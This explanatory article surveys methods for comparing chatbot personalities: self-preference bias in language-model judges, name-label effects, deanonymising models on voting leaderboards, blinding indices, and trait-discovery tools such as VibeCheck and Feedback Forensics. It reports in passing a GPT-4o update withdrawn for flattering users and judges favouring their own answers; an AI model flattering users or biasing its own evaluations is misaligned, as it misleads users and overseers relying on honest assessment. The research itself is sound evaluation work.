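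The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the ranks that other judges give the same answer. For the answer that model j wrote to question q, it is

D<sub>jq</sub> = [1 / (J − 1)] × Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> r<sub>kqj</sub> − r<sub>jqj</sub>

where J is the number of judges and r<sub>kqj</sub> is the rank that judge k gives the answer. The part before the minus sign is the average rank from the seven outside judges, and r<sub>jqj</sub> is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the outside judges place an answer at 4.2 on average and its own model places it at 3, the bias is 1.2 places.

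All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the order of the answers nor the scoring criteria explained it. When the judges ranked a sample of answers without the criteria, the bias was still 1.26 places.

Counting how often a judge prefers its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias, because it doesn't account for the quality of the answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the outside judges also placed them about second on average, so its bias was 0.97 places and could hardly have been larger. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, but this was still 0.73 places higher than the outside judges ranked them.

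Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges the same answers to 200 of the questions with the models' names attached. The judges' self-preference fell by 0.094 places, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it and may have increased it very slightly.

### How these results fit together

Names swung votes by up to 50 points among the blog posts but moved Answer Rank Bias by less than a tenth of a place. The results differ partly because Answer Rank Bias cancels out any opinion that all the judges share. Suppose the name "Claude" makes every judge move Claude's answer up one place. The final ranking changes, but the rank Claude gives its own answer and the average rank the other judges give it improve by the same amount, so the bias doesn't change. Most of the swings that Saraf and colleagues found look like shared opinions of this kind. Names could therefore have affected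 the ranking in the medical study a lot even though the bias changed little.

The labels also gave the judges different information. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows that this is its own name. A model may not know its exact version unless someone tells it.

Something other than names must explain the 1.22 places. Style is the obvious candidate, because self-preference appeared when judges read whole answers and, on average, disappeared when they read selections with no writing in them. Ansari and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but theirs also includes reasoning habits and preferred kinds of evidence.

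Shared opinions about medicine could produce the same result. A model that favors one drug will recommend it when answering and reward it when judging, and Answer Rank Bias would count this as self-preference. The story selections are some evidence against this explanation, because models also had consistent preferences there but did not reward them on average. However, choosing story ingredients is very different from choosing a treatment, and the two studies used different models and statistics. The doctors' review of the medical answers was also incomplete, so there is no independent check on which judges were right.

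The most likely reading is that names bias judges and that a familiar writing style can bias them even when names are hidden. Blinding removes only the first bias. To detect the second in a side-by-side comparison, a researcher can apply the idea behind Answer Rank Bias to win rates. If a model finds its own answers friendlier in 70% of pairs, and outside judges find them friendlier in 60% of the same pairs, the model's self-preference is 10 percentage points.

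Using only judges from developers whose models aren't being compared is safer still. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's bias towards its own answers, so it doesn't show how much a judge favours other models in its family.

### Labels and human judges

Labels sway people too, including when they judge style. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "Dream". Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct "human" and "AI" labels, and some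 saw those labels swapped.

| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. The original labels named Queneau, which might have given the text labeled as human-written extra prestige. But the models showed a bias of similar size when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

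*Label Over Logic?* (2026), which used comments with and without logical fallacies, found that labels biased people more than language models. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust, while the AI label made no significant difference.

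A label can change people's impression of a model without changing much else. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 US adults debated a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the conversation, people had less human-like trust in the chatbot when it was introduced as Chinese, but it was just as persuasive. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that the way researchers presented a model changed how people used it and what they thought of it, but not the quality of the output.

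The size of the effect on persona is uncertain, though, because neither experiment measured how much friendlier an answer seems when it is labeled "Claude". Haverals and Martin used labels that distinguished a human from a machine, and Liu and colleagues used invented brands.

### Whether hidden names stay hidden

Public voting sites run the largest blinded comparisons of chatbots. On LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names, and it uses the votes to produce a public ranking.

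Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, tested how well the answers alone give their source away. Each test used two answers to the same prompt, exactly one of which came from a target model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the success rates on prompts from the arena:

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 56% | 79% | 64% |
| Word counts | 71% | 89% | 85% |
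| Language-model judge with a few examples | 82% | 96% | 90% |
| Detector trained for the target | 91% | 100% | 95% |

The language-model judge is the most relevant here because language models do much of the judging in blinded comparisons. Without special training for the task, it was right at least 82% of the time, but its accuracy depended heavily on the prompts. On a standard set of instructions called Alpaca, it was right in only 62% to 68% of tests, while the trained detector was right in 89% to 98%.

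*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* had already reported high detection rates in January 2025. Its software, trained on many answers to the same prompt, identified most of the models tested with more than 95% accuracy.

Some models also identify themselves when asked. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. This way they traced 64 unreleased models to ten providers, but they could not identify another 14. Meta alone had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard.

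A model's description of its own identity is not always reliable. Most of the 37 responses from a model called "raspberry" did not disclose its identity, and three named Amazon. Responses from several other models identified them as OpenAI or Google models, but Singh and colleagues attributed these models to the arena's own research on routing prompts between models.

The arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, but this removes only the most obvious leaks. The detection rates show that anonymity depends on voters making little effort to identify the models. They are not evidence that ordinary voters recognise models, since most voters have neither a trained detector nor a reason to build one.

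### Testing whether the blinding worked

A researcher can measure how well judges recognise the models by asking them, after each comparison, which answer came from Model X. She then compares the share of correct guesses with chance, which is 50% if the order is random. With 200 independent guesses, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about seven points, so it would be just distinguishable from guessing. The margin should be wider if the same judges or prompts appear repeatedly.

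Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients who work out that they are taking the real drug may report feeling better. Researchers there measure recognition with a blinding index. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose the difference

p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>

where p<sub>A</sub> is the share of people in group A who guess that they are in group A, and p<sub>B</sub> is the share of people in group B who guess the same thing. Zero means that the guesses do not depend on the truth, and 1 means that everyone guesses correctly.

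In a side-by-side comparison, group A can be the pairs in which Model X's answer came first and group B the pairs in which it came second. Suppose each group has 100 pairs. Judges guess that the first answer is Model X's in 70 pairs from group A and 54 from group B. The index is 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16. The judges were right in 70 + 46 = 116 of the 200 pairs, a hit rate of 58%. When the groups are the same size, the hit rate is 50% plus half the index.

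Comparing the groups helps avoid mistaking a habit of guessing the same thing for knowledge. In one acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 of 44 patients who received acupuncture correctly guessed that they had, but 36 of the 45 patients who received a sham treatment also guessed acupuncture. The first figure alone would suggest poor blinding, but the index is −0.05, which is close to perfect blinding. Similarly, a judge who attributes every chatty answer to ChatGPT will be right about many of ChatGPT's answers without being able to recognise it.

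*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the simple index with two older ones that allow people to answer "don't know". The Bang index is the share of correct guesses in one group minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers included in the total, and its ideal value is zero. The James index runs from 0 to 1 and treats "don't know" as the best possible answer, so it reaches 1 when everyone says it. It also reaches 1 when everyone guesses wrongly, although that result doesn't suggest that people have no information.

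These indices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Suppose that in each group of 100 people, 15 guess correctly, none guess incorrectly and 85 say they don't know. The James index is 0.85 and the Bang index is 0.15 in each group, and both indicate successful blinding by the usual cutoffs. The simple index is 1, which indicates total failure, if the researcher drops the "don't know" answers, and 0.15 if she divides them equally between the two guesses.

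Petroff and colleagues recommend requiring everyone to guess. In their heart trial, 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another said they didn't know, a difference that probably reflects how staff asked the question. Requiring a guess also seems right for language-model judges, since a small change in the prompt could easily change how often they decline to answer.

Experts in a subject cannot always identify the source of what they are judging. In one trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either AI software or sonographers, the specialists who carry out ultrasound scans. When the cardiologists guessed the source, they were right 57% of the time, which gives a simple index of 0.14. In another trial, renowned soloists tried to tell new violins from old ones and were right in 33 of 64 guesses.

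The timing of the question also matters. Asking judges to guess the source before they give a verdict makes them think about the source while judging, and asking after every pair does the same for all later pairs. Human judges who have just chosen an answer may also guess that it came from their favourite model because they liked it. One solution is to collect all the verdicts before asking for guesses on a fresh set of pairs. With a language-model judge, the researcher can ask about the original pairs in separate calls.

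If judges guess which model wrote an answer more often than chance, the resulting bias depends on how much a name would sway them. The researcher can estimate this by showing some judges the true names and others the swapped ones, as in the experiments above. Suppose that Model X wins the friendliness comparison 20 points more often with the true names than with the swapped ones, and that believing an answer is Model X's sways judges as much as seeing the name. A correct guess then adds about 10 points to Model X's win rate, and a wrong guess subtracts about 10. With 58% of guesses correct, the net bias is 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 10 = 1.6 points, which would be acceptable in most studies. With 95% correct, it is 9 points, enough to make two equally friendly models look different.

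This calculation covers only the bias that comes from recognising a model. A language-model judge might do no better than chance at guessing which model wrote an answer and still prefer its own model's answers because the writing is familiar. A study that passes the blinding test therefore still needs outside judges.

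## Language-model judges that describe how two models differ

Asking which of two answers is friendlier tests a difference the researcher already suspects, but it misses others, such as how often each model mentions ethics. Since 2024, several groups have built software that shows a language model many pairs of answers, asks it to propose traits on which the two models differ, and tests each proposal on more pairs.

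### How VibeCheck finds traits

VibeCheck, the 2024 method of Dunlap and colleagues, starts from a set of prompts with one answer from each of two models. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a sample of 20 pairs, five at a time, and lists axes on which model A and model B differ. It describes both ends of each axis, then condenses the lists, keeping the axes that came up most often.
2. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, score a larger set of pairs on every axis. A pair gets 1 if A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are level or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0. The software averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so a 1 and a 0 make a 1.
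3. The software drops any axis on which the two judges agree too little (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or which barely separates the models. The measure of separation is the average score over all pairs, and the cut-off is 0.05.
4. A simple statistical model uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then reads the pairs that it got wrong and looks for axes that are not yet on the list. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds, and found that little changed after three to five.

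VibeCheck's main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where Llama-3-70b had become about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus despite doing worse on standard tests. VibeCheck described Llama as funnier, more conversational, heavier on formatting and less likely to comment on ethics. Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often as the other models.

With ten of these traits, the statistical model identified Llama's answer in 80% of new pairs and predicted which answer the user preferred in 61%. Guessing would give 50% for both. Dunlap and colleagues also tried ten common traits that GPT-4o had listed without looking at the data. With these, the statistical model identified Llama's answer in 72% of pairs and predicted preference in 61%. Searching the data for traits therefore made it easier to tell the models apart, but not to predict which answers people preferred.

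Each judge was from the same model family as at least one of the models being compared, and one judge, Llama-3-70b, was itself among those models. Their agreement on the ten traits ranged from a kappa of 0.64 for bold and italics to 0.32 for personal pronouns. The low figure for pronouns is odd, because a few lines of code could count them. For such traits, counting takes less compute than using a language-model judge and is probably more accurate.

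### From annotations to a strength score

Findeis and colleagues developed the Feedback Forensics toolkit from their earlier work, Inverse Constitutional AI. A "constitution" is a list of written principles for judging answers. Inverse Constitutional AI works backwards from people's choices between answers to principles that would explain those choices. A language model proposes principles, the software groups similar ones, and a judge tests them on the data.

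Feedback Forensics can find traits in the same way, but its main experiments use a fixed list of 40 so that results can be compared across models. It tests each trait separately by comparing two annotations of every pair of answers. The first comes from a language-model judge, which picks the answer that shows more of the trait or labels the pair "both" or "neither". The second marks the answer that came from the model under study. If the two annotations usually pick the same answer, that model shows more of the trait than the other. A researcher can replace the second annotation with people's votes to see which traits preferred answers tend to show.

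Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of annotations agree beyond chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. It leaves out pairs where the judge picked neither answer or both. The share of pairs that remain is called the relevance, and the toolkit's main measure is

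strength = κ × relevance

Strength ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model shows more of the trait than the other model and negative if it shows less.

Suppose a judge looks at 200 pairs and finds A warmer in 118, B warmer in 62, and no difference in 20. VibeCheck's separation score is (118 − 62) / 200 = 0.28. Relevance is 180 / 200 = 0.9, and observed agreement is 118 / 180 = 0.656. With chance agreement set at 0.5, kappa is (0.656 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.311. Strength is kappa times relevance, or 0.311 × 0.9 = 0.28.

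The two measures are always equal under that assumption. With w wins, l losses and n pairs in total, kappa is (w − l) / (w + l) and relevance is (w + l) / n, so their product is (w − l) / n. In practice, the tools can give different results for the same answers because VibeCheck uses two judges and turns order-dependent verdicts into ties, while Feedback Forensics used a single verdict from one judge.

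Setting chance agreement at 0.5 is right because the judge sees the answers in random order. The usual method estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks each position in the stored data. This fails if the file always lists model A first, because the annotation that marks A's answer then picks the first position every time. Expected agreement equals observed agreement, at 118 / 180, so kappa is zero. When Findeis and colleagues tried the usual method on ten models and 40 traits, it gave no usable result for any of the 400 combinations.

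A single number also doesn't show how common a trait is. A would score the same 0.28 if it were warmer in 56 pairs and the two models were equally warm in the other 144. Warmth would then be an occasional trait that always comes from A, whereas in the first example it is a mild tendency across nearly all pairs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* therefore reports both frequency, the share of pairs in which the judge sees the trait, and accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it comes from the expected model. The first example has a frequency of 90% and an accuracy of 66%, and the second has 28% and 100%.

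Multiplying kappa by relevance keeps rare traits from ranking first. In 10,000 pairs from the arena, Findeis and colleagues found that "more offensive" had the highest kappa with people's votes of any trait (0.74), but it applied to only 70 pairs, so its strength was 0.005. But a rare trait can be the most important one. *Simple LLM Baselines* compared a small Qwen model with a version that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The finding that the retrained model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. Its separation score would be 0.034, so VibeCheck's filter would have removed it.

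The same filter can let through traits on which the models don't differ. If two models are equally warm and a judge picks a winner in 180 of 200 pairs, the separation score will be at least 0.05 in either direction about half the time. Feedback Forensics adds a significance test and corrects it for the number of traits.

### How Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have changed

Findeis and colleagues gave 500 English prompts from the arena to ten models from three families. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with GPT-4o's. The table shows the strength of five traits in each family, from its oldest model to its newest. GPT-4o would score zero on all five because it is the baseline.

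| Trait | Claude (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7) | ChatGPT (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.3) | Gemini Pro (2.5, 3, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments the user's question | −0.07, −0.02, −0.05, −0.01 | 0.20, −0.10, 0.00 | 0.55, −0.03, 0.03 |
| Includes more ethical considerations | −0.04, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | −0.02, −0.06, −0.04 | 0.11, 0.06, 0.09 |
| Has a friendlier tone | −0.17, −0.02, −0.09, −0.01 | 0.26, −0.18, 0.14 | 0.48, −0.10, 0.04 |
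| Uses more bold and italics | −0.42, 0.11, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.69, −0.50, −0.43 | 0.71, 0.65, 0.68 |
| Is more verbose | −0.26, 0.09, −0.04, 0.09 | 0.23, −0.85, −0.58 | 0.74, 0.38, 0.59 |

The three model families became more alike in how often they compliment the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the user's question far more often than GPT-4o did, but its successors didn't, and the newest models of all three families are within 0.04 of one another on this measure. The families hardly differed on ethical considerations to begin with. Their formatting did not converge. Gemini kept using a lot of bold type, Claude started using more of it, and ChatGPT abruptly dropped it between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

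ChatGPT was the least stable family. For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family, then averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the three ChatGPT models were released closer together than the models in either other family. They left out GPT-4o because it was older than all the other models.

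Part of that gap comes from counting the same change several times. ChatGPT's four largest shifts were in bold type, verbosity, structured formatting and conciseness, which all reflect a move to shorter and plainer answers. Without those four traits, the averages are about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. ChatGPT is still the least stable, but by a smaller margin.

The families aren't perfectly matched either. The Claude series moves from the mid-sized Sonnet to the larger Opus, so some of its change over time may be a difference between product lines. That would make Claude look less stable than it is, which doesn't help explain ChatGPT's higher figure.

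### Checking the judge against people

Feedback Forensics tested the judge behind its strength scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against two of its authors, who labelled 101 pairs on ten traits without seeing the model's verdicts. When both the people and the model thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average. The two people agreed with each other equally often.

The average covers a wide range. Gemini matched the human labels in 95% of cases for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. The two people agreed with each other on factual correctness 90% of the time. Confidence was hard to judge even for people, who agreed on which answer was more confident in only 67% of cases.

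Deciding whether a trait is relevant at all was harder than deciding which answer shows more of it. The two people agreed on relevance in 82% of cases on average, but for politeness their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09). Because strength is multiplied by relevance, a judge that answers "neither" more often will report weaker traits from the same texts.

Taking a unanimous vote of several Gemini verdicts raised its agreement with people from 88% to 95%, but Findeis and colleagues decided this was not worth three times the cost. The larger gap in this check is that its ten traits did not include friendliness, enthusiasm or empathy, so the check does not show how well the judge handles the warmer side of tone. Two authors are also a small and unrepresentative panel.

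### Checking one judge against another

A judge can favour its own model's writing even when names are hidden, so using Gemini to describe Gemini models is risky. Findeis and colleagues therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 label all 4,971 comparisons again. To check for family bias, they took the gap between the two judges' scores for each model, then compared the average gap for each judge's own family with the average gap for ChatGPT models, which are related to neither judge.

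On friendliness, for example, Gemini scored the ChatGPT models an average of 0.16 lower than Claude Haiku did, which gives a baseline difference between the judges. The gap was 0.07 for Gemini models, 0.09 smaller than the baseline, and 0.23 for Claude models, 0.07 larger. Both judges' scores therefore slightly favoured their own model families on this trait.

Over all 40 traits, the lean averaged only 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude, because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the typical size was 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models, and the largest was 0.54, for "provides conclusions without full reasoning". Such a gap could arise without favouritism if the judges understand a trait differently, in a way that happens to suit one family's style.

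Ordinary disagreement between judges can matter more than family bias. Gemini scored the newest models as about as friendly as GPT-4o or slightly friendlier (−0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.14 for GPT-5.3 and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Haiku scored the same answers as clearly friendlier than GPT-4o's (0.29, 0.44 and 0.24, in the same order). Both judges still rated GPT-5.3 the friendliest, and the gaps between the three models were similar.

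Comparisons between models are generally more reliable than the scores. Where both judges found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. The main findings about change over time also hold in Claude Haiku's scores, where Gemini's habit of complimenting the user fell from 0.49 to 0.14. Averaging Claude Haiku's scores for the 40 traits in the same way as before gives about 0.44 for ChatGPT, 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini, so ChatGPT is again the least stable family.

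Different tools can also disagree when they use the same judge. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics and VibeCheck, both with GPT-4o-mini, to measure ten traits on 1,000 pairs with human votes. The tools agreed on the direction of the human preference for eight traits. They disagreed on verbosity and conciseness, which are the easiest of the ten to check by counting words. Feedback Forensics showed a clear preference for longer answers (0.23), while VibeCheck showed no preference.

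### Traits that come as a bundle

When a judge is asked about 40 traits, its 40 verdicts are not independent. Findeis and colleagues measured how often the judge's verdicts on one trait matched its verdicts on another. Some traits are linked by definition, such as verbosity and a lack of conciseness. Less obviously, the answer that the judge called more factually correct also tended to be the one it called better structured, longer, more confident and richer in examples.

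Better answers may in fact have all these qualities. The judge may instead rate answers with tidy headings as more accurate, which would fit its poor agreement with people on factual correctness. The verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right, but a researcher could test this by adding headings to an answer without changing the rest of the text and checking whether the verdict on accuracy changes.

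Software that searches for any difference between two models makes bundling worse. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after a change such as extra training. The software groups prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs and writes one description of how the two models differ. A second language model then reads the description and one new answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model rather than the other.

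A description passes if these scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. AUC measures this separation as the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Pope and colleagues checked whether the software could find a known difference by comparing a Gemini model with a copy given one of 36 persona instructions. They ran each persona four times, leaving out the prompts about that persona. The software named the hidden persona at least once in every run, but for only 65% of prompt groups, although nearly every group produced a description that passed the test.

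About a third of the descriptions therefore passed without naming the actual difference. Most of these named a related but vaguer trait. They still distinguished the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90 on their own group of prompts, compared with 0.96 for the correct descriptions. So a description can predict very well which model wrote an answer without being the best account of how the models differ.

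The descriptions are also often long. One for a Llama model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 covered digressions, sweeping claims, ethical limits, transparency and method of reasoning in one sentence. The test shows only that the description as a whole distinguishes the models, so any one of its five claims could be wrong. VibeCheck's axes are easier to interpret because the judges score each one separately.

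### Traits that judges miss

Nobody can list all the differences between two real models, so it is hard to know which ones a judge has missed. Dunlap and colleagues therefore tested VibeCheck against ten differences from an older study, in which 200 people had compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found counterparts for eight of them, although some matches were loose. For example, "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" was matched with refusing to answer questions outside the model's knowledge.

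VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts, which people had noticed, and that it stuck to the literal question while human answers drifted to related topics. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the GPT model proposing the traits shared the weaknesses it was meant to detect. Made-up facts are also harder to detect than a trait like formality, which is visible in the text, because the judge has to know or look up the truth to recognize an invented reference. A judge that does neither may list invented details as a sign of thoroughness.

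A study of tone could deliberately leave out fabrication, which is a matter of content rather than style. Leaving out whether a model answers the literal question is harder to justify, because that is part of how the model answers.

Language models can also miss a difference because there is too much text. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a known difference between two groups of machine-written stories about doctors. Half of the doctors were men in one group, and 80% were in the other. The task was to pick out this one systematic difference from the random variation in wording between stories.

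GPT-4o noticed the pronouns when it read ten full stories from each group, but 50 were too long for it to read at once. When the researchers kept only the first two sentences of each story, it succeeded with up to 100 per group and failed with 150 and 200. PySubgroup and Premise, two programs that look for words significantly more common in one group, failed with ten stories and succeeded with 50 to 200. Current models can read far more text at once than the older ones tested here, but word-counting software still has an advantage for differences that show up in particular words, because more data only makes it more reliable.

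On a harder test, where planted phrases of up to ten tokens turned formal emails into informal ones, Premise scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a combined measure of completeness and precision, and the other programs scored zero. Hedderich and colleagues' tool gives a person a list of word patterns to look into, such as "Dear" together with "Professor", and the person works out what they mean.

*Simple LLM Baselines* compared language-model judges with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. The two were about equally accurate, but they described differences at different levels. Given two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge wrote that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method detected more use of the vertical bar and hyphen, the characters that draw those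 tables. A count confirmed both findings, with tables appearing in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

In another test, researchers trained a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman, and neither method detected this. The model never revealed the assumption in its answers to ordinary prompts from real chatbot users, so no human or machine judge could have found it there. Both methods instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers that were sometimes repetitive or incomplete. The language-model method also reported made-up facts, the kind of fault that VibeCheck had missed in GPT-3.5.

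### The comparison model and the prompts

All these scores describe one model relative to another. Claude Opus 4.7, at 0.09, is "more verbose" only relative to GPT-4o, the reference. It would very likely be described as concise if the reference were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.59. Adding a third model or removing the reference changes every description, even though the model being described hasn't changed.

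Two models with the same score against GPT-4o may also differ from each other. Strength measures how often a model shows more of a trait, not how much more. An answer with one bold word counts the same as an answer with 50 when the other answer has none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same score for bold and italics (0.71 and 0.69), but one could still use twice as much as the other. Scores near the end of the scale, such as the 0.97 for verbosity between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, are even less informative about the size of the difference. A researcher who wants to know how two particular models differ should compare them directly.

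The choice of prompts matters just as much. Pope and colleagues tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, the software wrote 135 descriptions of how the model had changed, and none passed the test. This is reassuring because it shows that the software does not simply invent differences. With prompts that asked the model to complete text about particular people and things, about ten of 50 descriptions passed. According to these descriptions, the retrained model often left blanks or gave vague or incorrect answers. The effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, but it did not show up at all with the personality prompts.

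Some researchers deliberately choose prompts that make models respond differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "moral instruction". They drew random pairs of values and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both. In one request, a user who is meeting a board in 30 minutes wants a punchy paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

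Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score every answer. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two models' scores are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests divided most of the models substantially.

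On the requests with high disagreement, Claude 4 Opus also named the values that distinguished each model from the others. Claude models stood out for "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity", Gemini and Grok for "emotional depth" and "critical thinking", and OpenAI's models for efficiency and professional excellence. Other values, such as business effectiveness, did not differ clearly by company, although some models still expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

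This looks very different from the Feedback Forensics results, where ethical considerations barely separated the families. The two studies used different models and measures, so they are not directly comparable, but the prompts alone could explain the contrast. Most requests to a chatbot raise no ethical question, and every model will answer them without comment. A request for a misleading paragraph forces each model to take a position. Such prompts are useful for finding differences in models' priorities, but they are a poor way to measure how often a user would notice those differences.

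Claude may also have influenced how the study described it. The list of values came from conversations with Claude models, a Claude model identified the values in the answers, and five of the 12 models compared were Claude models. Zhang and colleagues did compare judges on a related task, in which Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 5,000 answers followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Claude judged that 48% of the answers broke the rules, compared with about 36% for each of the other two.

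The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than from carelessness. In one case, a user had asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer left both out but stated nothing false. o3 accepted the answer, while Claude judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy. Judges can also interpret trait names differently. If the question doesn't define "warm", one judge can read it as praising the user and another as taking care over the user's problem.

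## Panels of people who compare unlabelled answers

Researchers can use a language model to judge which of two chatbots sounds friendlier, but they have to ask people whether they would miss the friendlier one. In August 2025, many ChatGPT users said they missed a friendlier model, and the dispute led to two attempts to test their complaint blind.

### The complaints about GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours people were complaining that the new model was cold and robotic. Some difference was expected, because OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. In April it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update after a week because, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the model flattered users so much that many called it unusable.

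*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Paying customers also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. Within days, the company restored their access to GPT-4o.

These posts can't show whether GPT-5 wrote more coldly. The users knew which model they were reading and had not asked for the change, and some had developed a private language with GPT-4o that the new model did not follow. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

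An anonymous developer then built a website where anyone could vote blind. A visitor chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unlabelled answers in each, and learned at the end which model had won more often. About two weeks after the launch, VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5.

The published results are weak evidence because visitors chose whether to take the test and whether to share their result. Someone who had criticised GPT-5 and then voted for it might or might not have posted the result, and nobody knows which was more common. Each result is also very noisy. If a visitor prefers GPT-4o's answers 60% of the time, GPT-5 would still win a five-round test about 32% of the time.

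The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to see which was which. This improved the blinding, but it meant the test couldn't detect differences in length, which were part of what people were arguing about. One Reddit user, who had been attached to GPT-4.5, complained of getting a single sentence where there used to be "a little paragraph with an exclamation point".

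### Surge AI's panel

Surge AI ran a much more careful comparison. The company sells human evaluations and training data to AI labs, so it benefits if labs decide they need people to judge personality. Surge paid for the study, and no lab took part.

Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations, which took 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on topics that bring out personality, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered as "Model A" and "Model B", with the labels randomised for each conversation. The evaluators gave each model 13 ratings, on qualities such as length, tone, emotional intelligence and sycophancy, and explained their ratings in writing. They also said which response was better overall.

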